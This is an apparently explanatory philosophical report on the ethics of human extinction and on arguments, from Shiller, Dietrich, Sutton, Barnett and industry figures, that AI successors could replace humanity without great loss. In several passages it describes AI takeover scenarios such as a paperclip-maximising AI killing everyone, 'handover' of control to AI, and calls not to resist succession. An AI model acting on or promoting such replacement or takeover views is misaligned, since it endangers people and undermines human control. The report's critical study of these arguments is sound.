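# Would it be bad if artificial successors replaced humanity? The ethics of human extinction and the bearing of divine providence

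## What counts as human extinction, and what counts as replacement

Human extinction is the permanent end of the human species. A nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, an artificial superintelligence or many generations of having too few children might cause it. Philosophers ask what would be bad about it, if anything. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls this inquiry existential ethics and notes that philosophers began to explore its full range of positions only around 2015.

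Some writers hold that humanity could end without great loss, provided that artificial minds carried on in its place. Such minds would be artificial successors, whether humans or their machines built them. The terms "human" and "extinction" need defining before anyone can assess this claim, because people who use them in different senses can reach opposite verdicts on the same future.

### Going extinct and being extinct

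Going extinct is the process by which humanity ends, and being extinct is the lasting state in which there are no humans. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. One person may fear a painful death but not dread no longer existing, while another may dread not existing even if dying were painless.

Torres imagines asking two people whether it would be bad if a pandemic caused our extinction. Both say yes. The first is thinking of the suffering and the roughly 8 billion lives cut short. The second is also thinking of the people who would never be born, and may well consider this the larger part of the loss. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years.

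Both would deplore the pandemic, so a gentler case shows their disagreement more clearly. Suppose everyone freely decided to have no children, and the last people died of old age about a century later. Someone who minds only the process of going extinct would find little to regret, except perhaps the loneliness of the last generation, while someone who minds the state of being extinct would regret it a great deal. On what philosophers call an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct is bad. On a further-loss view, being extinct is a loss in addition to the suffering and deaths on the way. On a pro-extinctionist view, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

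If artificial successors replaced humanity, the world would contain them but no humans. Anyone who regards being extinct as a loss must then ask whether the successors make up for it.

### Terminal extinction, final extinction and gradual change

Torres (2023) distinguishes several meanings of "extinction" in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, an essay for a general audience. Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* ceases to exist for good, whether or not anything succeeds it. If computer scientists created a population of intelligent machines and the number of humans then dwindled to zero, humanity would have gone terminally extinct, with the machines as its successors.

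Final extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* ceases to exist for good and leaves no successors, for example if a virus killed everyone and no machines or altered descendants carried on. Every final extinction is therefore also terminal, but a terminal extinction that leaves successors is not final.

In a stock example, a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, kills everyone in order to turn the available matter into paperclips. Torres points out that this would be terminal but not final extinction, because the AI outlives humanity and so succeeds it. That may look perverse, but "successor" here means only what comes after and implies no approval. Torres uses a further term, "normative extinction", for cases in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Someone who thinks that a world without consciousness contains nothing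 of value would regard the world of a paperclip maker that isn't conscious as no better than a dead one.

Gradual change into another species is different again. Suppose that parents alter their children's genes, and those children alter their own children's, until the people of some later century could no longer interbreed with the people of today. In the comments under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres calls this phyletic extinction. *Homo sapiens* has gone, so by the letter of the definition this too is terminal extinction. Yet nobody need have died early, and no one could point to the last human. (In the same comments Torres uses "terminal extinction" for an end without successors, which the later essay calls final extinction, so the older texts need some care.)

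### The narrow and the broad meaning of "human"

In the narrow, biological sense, humanity is the species *Homo sapiens*, and it ends when its last member dies. Several of the philosophers who have done most to make extinction a serious topic use a broader meaning. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) takes "humanity" to mean "Earth-originating intelligent life". He sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a species match the boundaries of what we have reason to value. In his view, if our descendants changed so much that they became a new species, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable.

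Bostrom's examples in that passage are evolution and self-modification, but the idea extends to other cases. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk*, the FAQ of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre he founded, mentions humans replacing themselves alongside humans evolving into another species. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones.

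*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the clearest argument for the broad meaning. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that destroys humanity's long-term prospects. Greaves starts from the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, and revises it in three ways. First, she counts only a premature end as a catastrophe, because physics guarantees that humanity will end at some point. Second, she drops the reference to the human species. She argues that humans are special among the animals on Earth because they have a high capacity for well-being and the intelligence to develop technology. If another kind of being with both took over, the change need not be a catastrophe "from the impartial point of view". Third, she holds that it doesn't matter whether such beings live on Earth or elsewhere. This leaves the premature extinction of Earth-originating,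 intelligent, sentient life, where "sentient" means able to feel. She later broadens the definition to include disasters that people survive, but still doesn't limit it to the human species.

These definitions do not use biology as the criterion, but they differ in what they use instead. The difference becomes clear when we apply them to particular futures.

| What happens | *Homo sapiens* only | Bostrom | Greaves and MacAskill |
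|---|---|---|---|
| A virus kills everyone and nothing follows | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
| Humans change by degrees into a new species | Extinction | Survival | Survival, if the new species has comparable moral status |
| Machines without consciousness outlast all humans | Extinction | Survival, if such machines count as intelligent life | Extinction, if moral status requires consciousness |
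| Conscious machines of comparable moral status outlast all humans | Extinction | Survival | Survival |

Bostrom's entry in the third row is less of a problem than it looks, because he does not think intelligence is enough for a desirable future. His concept of existential risk also covers futures in which intelligent life survives but permanently loses its potential. So when he says that humanity survives, he does not imply that the outcome is good. He also does not define existential catastrophes as bad, although he expects most of them to be.

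Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, resists the broad meaning, though she comes close to accepting it. She imagines cases in which people survive but humanity seems to be over. In one, a catastrophe leaves a man and a woman who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In a third, every human life is wretched. If these cases persuade us, then humanity must include what living humans can do and how well they live, as well as their survival. But if humanity consisted only of abilities and flourishing, machines with the same abilities could count as humanity even if there were no humans.

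She does not go that far. Her own definition requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity would end if machines replaced us, even if they could do everything we can. To explain why bodies should matter, she borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea that we care whether our own species reasons and makes music because we feel kinship with our own kind, though it may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos which species does.

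This definition strangely implies that people who lived for ever under a brutal world government would not count as humanity. A more general difficulty affects the broad definitions just as much. Finneron-Burns observes that philosophers tend to build their reasons for valuing humanity into the meaning of the word. Once they have done so, whether we call the machines "human" is no evidence of whether replacement would be harmless or tragic. It seems cleaner to keep "human" for *Homo sapiens* and then argue openly about whether anything would be lost.

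The ambiguity has practical effects. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The statement does not define extinction, so someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to continue could sign it, and so could someone who hopes that better minds will replace us and fears only that we might die before building them.

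Torres concludes, more harshly, that many people who use the broad definition are indifferent to the fate of our species or would be glad if it died out. Some writers do argue outright for replacement, but the broad definition by itself does not commit anyone to that view. Greaves claims only that a takeover by other beings need not be a catastrophe, and a person can believe this while strongly preferring that humans survive.

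### Replacement, transformation and loss of control

Terminal extinction with a successor can happen through replacement, in which humans die out and other beings take their place, or through transformation, in which humans or their descendants gradually change into something else. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, compares replacement to the arrival of an invasive species on an island. Successionism is the view that AI ought to replace humanity in this way, even if humans go extinct as a result. Torres objects that the recent attention to successionists obscures a larger group in the technology industry who reject successionism but hope the posthuman future will belong to altered versions of ourselves, merged with machines or with minds moved into computers.

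Mind uploading shows that the boundary is not sharp. An upload is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain that, if successful, preserves their memories, values and consciousness. If the person survives the procedure, a world of uploads is a transformed humanity. If the procedure only makes a copy and the original dies, it looks much more like replacement. An outside observer might be unable to tell which had happened. Finneron-Burns's definition treats both outcomes alike, since neither leaves any human bodies.

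New beings could also appear while humans remain. Torres calls the hope for this the coexistence view and thinks it implausible, because humans would be useless to far more capable beings and would consume resources that those beings wanted. This prediction is less certain than Torres suggests. People protect many animals that are of no use to them, although they have also wiped out many species.

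Coexistence could be unpleasant for humans. They might live on as something like pets, or, in a case Greaves describes, under a totalitarian regime that advanced technology has made permanent. They would have lost control of their future but would still be alive. Such an outcome might be as bad as extinction, or worse, but it is neither extinction in the narrow sense nor replacement in the sense discussed here, though it could well lead to either. So even if machines should govern, it doesn't follow that humans should disappear.

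### Bad, wrong, and valuable for its own sake

"Bad" applies to outcomes, which can be better or worse than one another, and "wrong" applies to acts that ought not to be done. Greaves and MacAskill draw the same distinction between axiological claims, which concern value, and deontic claims, which concern what we ought to do. An asteroid that no one could deflect might cause a terrible outcome without anyone having acted wrongly. If someone killed every human to make room for machines with happier lives, a philosopher might grant that the resulting world contained more happiness and still insist that the killing was wrong. Showing that a world of machines would be better therefore does not show that anyone may bring it about.

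Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art may be, and not for what it brings about, as money is. The philosopher Johann Frick attributes final value to humanity. In discussing his view, Finneron-Burns contrasts the Great Sphinx of Giza, which can be preserved without building more sphinxes, with a forest, which survives only if new trees grow as the old ones die. Humanity is more like the forest. This leaves open whether artificial successors would continue humanity, as new trees continue a forest, or replace it with something else. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, reports that several theorists base our reasons to prevent extinction on values of this kind as well as on the welfare of future lives. If they are right, a world of machines could contain as much welfare as ours and still lack something of value.

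A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. A dog has moral status, unlike a bicycle, so kicking it wrongs the dog and not merely its owner. Whether an artificial mind could have moral status is disputed. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers the possibility of minds with higher moral status than ours, and warns that ignoring their interests could be a moral catastrophe, while respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. Even if artificial minds had the same moral status as humans, that would not settle whether they may replace us, since two strangers have equal moral status and it is still wrong to kill one to make room for the other.

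For most of Western history, hardly anyone asked about any of this. One reason, according to Torres, is that Christians believed human extinction had no part in God's plan, and there is little point in evaluating what cannot happen. Many people still believe in providence, God's knowing and purposeful government of the world, and for them the ethics of extinction is partly theological. This report therefore considers whether it would be bad if artificial successors replaced humanity. It also considers whether providence implies that human extinction cannot happen, or that it would be less bad than it seems.

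## The argument that humans are disposable

Anyone who holds that artificial minds could replace humanity without great loss is calling humans disposable. People call things disposable for quite different reasons, and the argument for replacement depends on only one.

### What "disposable" can mean

A paper cup is disposable because it is worth almost nothing. Someone might think humanity is disposable for the same reason, perhaps because they believe that human lives are miserable or that humans do terrible harm to other species.

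A banknote is disposable in a different sense. Its owner would mind losing it, but wouldn't mind swapping it for another of the same value. Philosophers call things fungible when one can replace another of equal value with nothing lost.

Scaffolding is disposable because it has served its purpose once the building stands. Humanity would be like scaffolding if its purpose were to produce something else, such as a greater intelligence, and it had done so.

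The argument needs only the sense in which a banknote is disposable. Its defenders can agree that human lives are immensely valuable, so long as other lives could contain as much value. They also don't need to suppose that humanity has a job to finish. Finishing a job doesn't make anyone disposable. A retired midwife has finished her work, but her death would be no less of a loss. It is also unclear who other than God could have given humanity such a job.

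### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Apart from the harm to people alive at the time, what is bad about humanity's end is the loss of what valuable future lives would have contained, such as happiness, love, knowledge and art.
2. It does not matter in itself who lives those lives.
3. Artificial successors could live lives at least as good, and enough of them to make up for the human lives that never happen.
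4. Humanity could give way to such successors without anyone doing serious wrong.

So replacement need be no great loss.

Premises 1 to 3 are about being extinct, and premise 4 is about going extinct. Premise 3 describes only what successors could be like, so the argument does not imply that the AI systems of 2026 would be good enough. It also does not imply that anyone should bring about replacement. To show that, a defender has to add that the successors' lives would be better than ours and that we have reason to bring about a better future when we can.

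Critics can reject premise 1 in two ways. Some think that humanity or its traditions have final value, so more would be lost than the contents of future lives. Others hold an equivalence view, on which being extinct is no loss at all. The equivalence view doesn't support those who want humans to survive, because it implies that a gentle end would be no great loss even if nothing came after us.

Some people reject premise 2 because they think a particular being can have value that a replacement would not inherit, much as a parent loves a particular child and would not transfer that love to a more gifted one. Many religious believers would also reject it, because they think God made humans in his image and gave them a place that nothing else can fill. People who doubt that a machine could be conscious, or that we could ever find out, object to premise 3. Premise 4 will seem naive to anyone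 who expects the change to involve killing, or a few people deciding for everyone else.

### Shiller's case for artificial replacement

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) uses two assumptions to argue for the stronger claim that we have moral reason to replace ourselves.

Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we wish. They could be conscious, fall in love, write novels full of self-doubt and have free will in whatever sense we have it. He admits that consciousness is the most controversial of these, and he only sketches a defence. Neurons appear to control our behaviour, and engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do, so they should eventually be able to build something that behaves as we do. That would not settle whether it feels anything, but we already believe that animals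 have experiences because similar processes make them behave somewhat as we do. Shiller thinks we would be under pressure to believe the same of the machines.

He also assumes that human failings will be comparatively easy to leave out. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, we age, want things we cannot have, act against our own interests and treat one another cruelly. A designer would not need to copy these failings.

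The assumption about failings has held up less well than the rest of the paper. Shiller imagines designers choosing the traits of a mind, whereas today's developers train their systems on huge amounts of human writing and then try to correct the results. According to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial*, Musk, whose companies build AI models and humanoid robots, said in October 2026 that people should avoid putting too many dystopian stories about AI online, because AI systems learn from everything there. Shiller's "comparatively easy" now looks optimistic, though better methods may come.

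The moral part of the case depends on what Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle: we should make later generations much better off if we can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice. He supports it by comparison with a Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which he expects more people to accept already. This second principle forbids us to improve our own well-being if that would leave future generations worse off by far more than we gain. Both principles apply even if our choice changes who those future beings are.

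The clause about who they are deals with the non-identity problem. Suppose we keep burning coal because it makes us richer. Our policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so a century from now different people will exist than if we had chosen a cleaner policy. The people in the hotter world cannot complain that we made them worse off, since under the cleaner policy they would never have existed. If their lives are worth living, our policy may even have benefited them. Most of us still think the policy is wrong, so it seems that we can act wrongly towards the future without making any particular person worse off.

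Someone might accept a duty not to harm future generations but deny any duty to benefit them. Shiller considers two defenses of this position. One holds that it is worse to cause harm than to allow it. He doubts this, and suspects it seems plausible only because people confuse it with the difference between intending a result and merely foreseeing it, which has no bearing on either principle.

The other defence is that lowering well-being is worse than failing to raise it. Shiller's ingenious reply is that when our choice determines who will exist, we don't raise or lower anyone's well-being. We only choose between different populations with different levels of well-being, so a duty not to choose the lower level is the same as a duty to choose the higher one.

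He adds that nearly every large policy will do both harm and good in the far future, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything. This argument proves less than he needs, because benefits might offset harms without giving us a reason to create happy beings when there is no harm to offset. The argument about levels suits his purpose better, since either humans or machines will populate the future whatever we choose.

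Shiller applies the principle by comparing it with a proposal by the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who holds that parents who can select among possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life. Savulescu had medical choices about human reproduction in mind, but Shiller asks why the options should include only biological children. If an artificial child would have a better life, Savulescu's reasoning seems to favour that child, and it is morally irrelevant that the child is made of silicon. Shiller prefers his own principle because it covers every later generation, and a lasting utopia would give us far more reason to act than a single fortunate generation would.

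He argues that human lives fall well short of the best possible lives, and that well-designed artificial lives would come much closer. Land, energy, raw materials and effort are limited, and they would yield more well-being if we used them for artificial beings. He concludes with the Artificial Replacement Thesis, which says that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and give the resources to them. In a footnote he says that a stronger thesis, that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, is about as plausible, because nature contains so much suffering.

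Shiller attaches conditions that make this much milder than it sounds. He does not defend forcing replacement on people who object, and his proposal involves no suicide. Humans could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. The final generation need not be lonely, since they would have their artificial offspring for company. He also does not claim that we are obliged to do any of this. People may have a right to decide what kind of children to have, and he concludes only that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do as a species.

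Together, these conditions make Shiller's thesis odd, because nobody may enforce the extinction he recommends and even a small community could prevent it. If people may have biological children, the species ends only if everyone of childbearing age chooses not to.

Shiller answers three objections. One is that imperfection makes our lives better, because a life without obstacles or failure would lack depth. He accepts that some difficulty is good for us but thinks it very unlikely that evolution happened to give us the ideal amount. We don't teach our children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency later. And if a good life does need some heartbreak, designers could provide for it.

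Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that weren't designed for easy repair, especially since genes and environment interact in complicated ways. Even perfected humans would need food and a good deal of space, whereas artificial beings might need much less. The argument about ease rests on an uncertain prediction about how two technologies will develop. The argument about resources would still hold even if improving humans proved easier, but only if artificial beings do need fewer resources.

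The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial beings could be far more varied than we are, and that humanity has greatly damaged natural diversity. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. But he concedes that we could keep a small number of humans in communities of their own. This fits the spirit of his proposal, but *Homo sapiens* would then not be extinct. The proposal becomes a claim about who should get most of the resources, and a person could accept it without wanting humanity to end.

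Shiller recognises that some readers will treat the paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He suggests they could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had made one. He calls this very reasonable but risky for anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant, because they would have to accept the conclusion if science proved them wrong. They could also say that humans have some value that nothing else can replace, but he cannot see what it would be. Artificial beings couldn't be natural, by definition, but he thinks it arbitrary to treat naturalness as a supreme virtue.

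Finally, readers could say that we owe very little to future generations, a position that Shiller considers extreme. That would block his conclusion that we have reason to replace ourselves, but it would not show that our extinction would be a loss. Someone who holds a person-affecting view, for example, may see no reason to create happy machines or more happy humans.

Shiller suspects that much of the remaining resistance is bias, like favouritism towards one's own sex or race. This comparison may be unfair. His principle applies only when we would lose comparatively little, and many people would regard the end of their families, languages and religions as a heavy loss even if their own lives stayed comfortable. Calling their attachment to these things a bias assumes premise 2, which is disputed.

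### Predicting, accepting and urging replacement

A person can predict that machines will replace us without approving of it, and can accept the prospect calmly without wanting to hasten it. Several writers move between these attitudes, sometimes within a few pages.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) a world in which humanity's own artificial offspring had displaced it. In *Robot* (1999), he went further and argued that we should give these offspring every advantage and bow out when we have nothing left to contribute. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked in *Scientific American* in 1994 whether robots would inherit the Earth, and answered that they would, but that they would be our children. Much of his essay concerns people replacing parts of their own brains and bodies, so he was describing the transformation of humanity at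 least as much as its replacement.

Arguments in this literature rely heavily on comparing artificial successors to children. The comparison makes replacement look like the ordinary succession of generations, in which parents die and nobody thinks the family has suffered a catastrophe. But children don't usually kill their parents to take their property, as artificial successors might.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI systems through rewards), has drawn the same comparison. Lovely reports in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* that Sutton said in July 2023 that AI might push us out of existence and that "we should not resist succession". Lovely also quotes a 2015 talk in which Sutton imagined that everything had failed and AI had killed us all, then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". That question is easier than the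 case he had just described, because a person can be content for something else to come after humanity and still be appalled that it killed everyone.

By 2025, when he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, Sutton accepted the replacement of humanity on an explicit condition. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces long passages from an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay whose writer interviewed him. Sutton asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the writer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually. He thought "it would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. He does not claim that this condition has been met. His advice not to resist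 goes beyond his conditional acceptance, because anyone who takes the condition seriously would want to check whether it holds before giving up resistance.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts less than Sutton does. He regards human extinction as a devastating tragedy in which eight billion people would die, and he does not want an AI to replace him or anyone else by force. But he disputes the claim that extinction would be astronomically bad because it would destroy every chance of a great civilisation in space. If AIs killed us, he argues, they could build such a civilisation themselves, and an impartial utilitarian should value it as much as one built by humans. Of the four premises, Barnett accepts something like the first three and insists that a violent takeover would not satisfy the fourth.

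The difference affects policy. If extinction would wipe out all future value, then almost any sacrifice is worth making to reduce the risk slightly. Barnett thinks this reasoning leads people to support pauses in AI development that could result in many deaths by delaying medical advances. On his view, it might be better to continue development, even at a slightly higher risk of extinction. This depends heavily on a stronger version of premise 3 than the argument needs. The argument requires only that successors could have good lives, whereas Barnett has to think it reasonably likely that the particular AIs that had killed us would create something of value.

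Eric Dietrich (2007) argues in *After The Humans Are Gone* that we should build a race of machines that keeps only what is good in us, and then die out. He begins with the harm we do to other species. He cites an estimate by the biologist E. O. Wilson that half of all species will be extinct within a century if the destruction continues at its current rate, and he concludes that "humans are asteroids". We also abuse, rape and murder one another, and Dietrich blames much of this on our evolutionary inheritance, which he thinks education cannot overcome. In his view, art and science used to justify our continued existence despite this harm, but they no longer do now that machines might carry them on.

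Dietrich's heading for this plan, "A Modest Proposal", comes from Jonathan Swift's satire about eating babies, but he argues for the plan in earnest. He comes closer than Shiller to the paper-cup sense of "disposable", though he does not think humanity should simply vanish. Shiller wants the successors to be happier than we are, while Dietrich wants them to be kinder.

The weak point in Dietrich's case is his pessimism about education. Many researchers reject his evolutionary explanation of rape. Even if he is right about the origins of violence, some societies are far less violent than others despite sharing the same evolutionary inheritance, so teaching, law and custom must be able to reduce violence more than he allows.

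Dietrich discusses an objection that he calls Weinberg's Problem, after the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more it also seems pointless. The objection is that the machines would inherit a finished scientific view of the world from us, and so would never have believed that thunder was a god. Without awe, they might produce no art and no deep science, and would be decent and dull. Dietrich replies that scientific knowledge threatens our own sense of wonder too, and that the machines would still have philosophy. They would be conscious without being able to explain consciousness, and would puzzle over why such questions have gone unanswered since Plato. He may be right, but he assumes that the machines will be conscious, and the most serious doubts about premise 3 begin with that assumption.

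Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who writes and organises events about life after humanity, sees creating a successor to humanity as a moral aim. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. He has also called for international coordination to prevent a reckless race from producing an unworthy successor.

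### Successionism in 2025 and 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* essay gave the name "Cheerful Apocalyptics" to people in the AI industry who are untroubled by the idea that AI might push humanity aside. In the passages on Slashdot, the writer describes this as a niche position with some influential supporters. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft who dislikes the idea, told the writer that he constantly hears it at dinners and parties among AI researchers, some of whom say that having children makes people too committed to the human species. Lanier thinks that few people hold this view but that those who do are in positions of great influence. His account is valuable because he moves in these circles, but it is one critic's impression and doesn't show how many of the researchers were serious.

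Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is the most famous supposed member of the group, but the evidence about him is second-hand. The book *Life 3.0* describes a conversation in which he called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. In a December 2026 interview, summarised in Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026), Musk said that Page had accused him of speciesism, prejudice in favour of one's own species, for wanting to preserve humanity. Musk said he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google because of this disagreement. His account should be treated with some caution because he and Page have been business rivals.

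Musk's position has become harder to identify. On 3 August 2014, in a post that Arena's *The Silicon Man* reprints, he wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but thought it increasingly probable that they were. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and loads its operating system, and then has nothing more to do. In April 2025 he repeated the prediction without the word "hope". In a post from around the start of October 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

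The post implies that humanity could count as successful if its creation spread through space, which is compatible with humans going too. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) goes further, treating the post as support for a plan in which AI tramples humanity on its way to colonising the universe. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that Musk still has concerns about safety. Later that October, he said he could not imagine humans staying in control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence, and that he hoped the AI would be nice to us. On 1 December he said he wanted a future in which both humanity and AI develop, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu*.

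In these statements, Musk predicts that humans will lose control and shows some acceptance of this, but he does not urge extinction. A bootloader, his metaphor for humanity, is disposable because it has finished its role. The argument requires more than this, since even if producing superintelligence were a great success for humanity, it would not follow that humanity could then disappear without loss.

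Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the same metaphor in a 2017 blog post quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. He wrote that we could either be the bootloader and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch" or find a way to merge with the machines, and he preferred to merge. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that his merge would mean the extinction of our species, because everyone would end up as a digital mind. That would be terminal extinction if nobody stayed behind in a human body. But Altman hopes that people will survive the change, so he belongs with those who favour transformation, not the successionists.

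The philosopher Nick Land is more radical than anyone in the industry. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) gives a hostile summary of Vincent Lê's June 2026 *Aeon* essay about him. Land sees capitalism as a force driving towards artificial superintelligence and human extinction, and he mocks the belief that reality revolves around us. His view isn't really a version of the four-premise argument, because a thinker who abandons human standards of value altogether has no obvious way to show that the machines' lives would be as good as ours.

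Mother Jones calls successionism a growing movement, but public statements give this only limited support. Shiller, Dietrich and Faggella urge replacement, though two of them wrote years before the current excitement and the three want it for different reasons. Sutton accepts it conditionally, and Musk and Altman have made statements that suggest both support and opposition. More people may well believe in it privately, as Lanier suggests, but publicly there are a handful of advocates and a larger number of people who find the idea less shocking than most of us would.

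In late 2026 a related dispute about "handoverism", the idea of letting AI systems take charge of the world, made it harder to tell who believes what. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the AI companies have no good plan for avoiding this outcome if they build superintelligence, even though most of their leaders know that people don't want it. Jan Leike, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, denied that he favoured a handover. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote in November that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The dispute is about who should be in control, and a person could favour a handover for the sake of the humans who would live under it.

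## How bad it would be to end humanity's future with no successor

Artificial successors can make up for the end of humanity only to the extent that its end is a loss. The size of that loss is easiest to judge for final extinction, where nobody comes after us. The simplest part of the loss to count is welfare, meaning how good the lives of future people would have been.

### Three families of view

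Torres sorts the possible answers into equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views. Almost everyone in all three camps agrees that extinction would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short. To show how the views differ, Torres graphs how bad a catastrophe is against the number of people it kills. The line rises steadily with each death until the last person dies. It then goes flat on the equivalence view, jumps up on the further-loss view and falls on the pro-extinctionist view.

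For an equivalence theorist, extinction is simply the catastrophe with the highest possible death toll. Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications, but insists that extinction would still be terrible. Eight billion deaths are more than anyone can imagine, and the victims might also suffer in a way that the victims of other disasters do not, because they couldn't take comfort in knowing that the world would go on. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), whose narrator outlives everyone else in a plague, is largely about this kind of despair.

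The philosopher Henry Sidgwick was probably the first to state a further-loss view clearly. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he saw nothing wrong with one person choosing celibacy, but thought that for a utilitarian a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Nobody has to suffer or die early in this case, so the crime can only be the loss of future happiness. His reasoning fits the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. Other further-loss theorists care more about humanity's unfinished projects or its cosmic significance.

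Pro-extinctionists have several reasons for thinking an empty world would be better. The German pessimists Philipp Mainländer and Eduard von Hartmann thought existence itself was full of suffering. Others think life could be good but object to how much poverty, violence and illness it contains. Some environmentalists, including those in the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", think human extinction would benefit the rest of nature. Hardly any of them favour killing anyone. They also need not think an empty world would be good. The philosopher Simon Knutsson calls it the best possible world but would not call it good.

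### Parfit's comparison

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would agree that peace is best and that killing everyone is worst. Parfit asks which difference is greater, the one between peace and the first war or the one between the two wars. He expects most people to choose the former, but he thinks the latter is far greater.

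Suppose that 8 billion people are alive now and that, if peace held, the Earth would support 10 billion at a time for another billion years, each living to 100. That makes 10¹⁹ years of life, or 10¹⁷ lives. For every person alive today, more than 12 million would live later.

A war that killed 99% of humanity would kill 7.92 billion people and leave 80 million. Pettigrew's *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022) works through a similar case and supposes that the survivors would rebuild the population within a thousand years. If the population stayed 7.92 billion lower for all of that time, the world would lose nearly 8 trillion years of life, or about 79 billion full lives. If the war killed everyone, practically all of the 10¹⁷ lives would be lost.

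| | From peace to 99% dead | From 99% to 100% dead |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view, counting deaths | 7.92 billion deaths | 80 million more deaths |
| Total view, counting 100-year lives | About 79 billion lives | About 10¹⁷ lives |

On an equivalence view that counts only deaths, the step from peace to 99% dead is 99 times as great as the step from 99% to 100%. On the total view, the step from 99% to 100% is more than a million times as great as the step from peace to 99%. The second result assumes that future lives would be worth living on the whole. If their joys and miseries cancelled out, their total value would be zero however many lives there were.

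This arithmetic has strongly influenced charitable giving. Pettigrew imagines a donation to a malaria charity that has a 90% chance of saving ten children, each of whom would live another 70 years. The expected gain is 630 years of life. The same money might instead lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million billion. With a future of this size, the expected gain from that reduction is about 9,000 years of life.

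Many longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, use much larger numbers. Bostrom's estimates reach 10⁵⁸ lives only by including digital people in computers spread across the reachable universe. Nearly all the lives lost in that calculation are therefore artificial, and artificial successors might be good at creating such lives.

### Adding a successor

Now suppose the war kills everyone, but artificial minds survive and go on to live 10¹⁷ lives, each as good as the human life it replaces. On the total view, there is no further loss beyond the 8 billion deaths and all the suffering they involve. On an equivalence view, the successors make no difference, since the deaths were the whole loss to begin with.

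The total view also makes the deaths themselves easy to outweigh. If people alive today have 50 years left on average, killing them all destroys 400 billion years of life, or 4 billion full lives. Successors could make up for this if their lives were better than ours by one part in 25 million.

The 99% war meant a loss of up to 79 billion lives' worth of welfare while the survivors slowly rebuilt. If successors could reach their full numbers at once, killing every human would mean a loss of only about 4 billion. On the total view, then, it would be better for the war to kill everyone and leave successors than to spare 80 million people. Most people will find this hard to believe. A defender of the total view can add that killing people is wrong even when it leads to a better outcome, but must still accept that this outcome is better.

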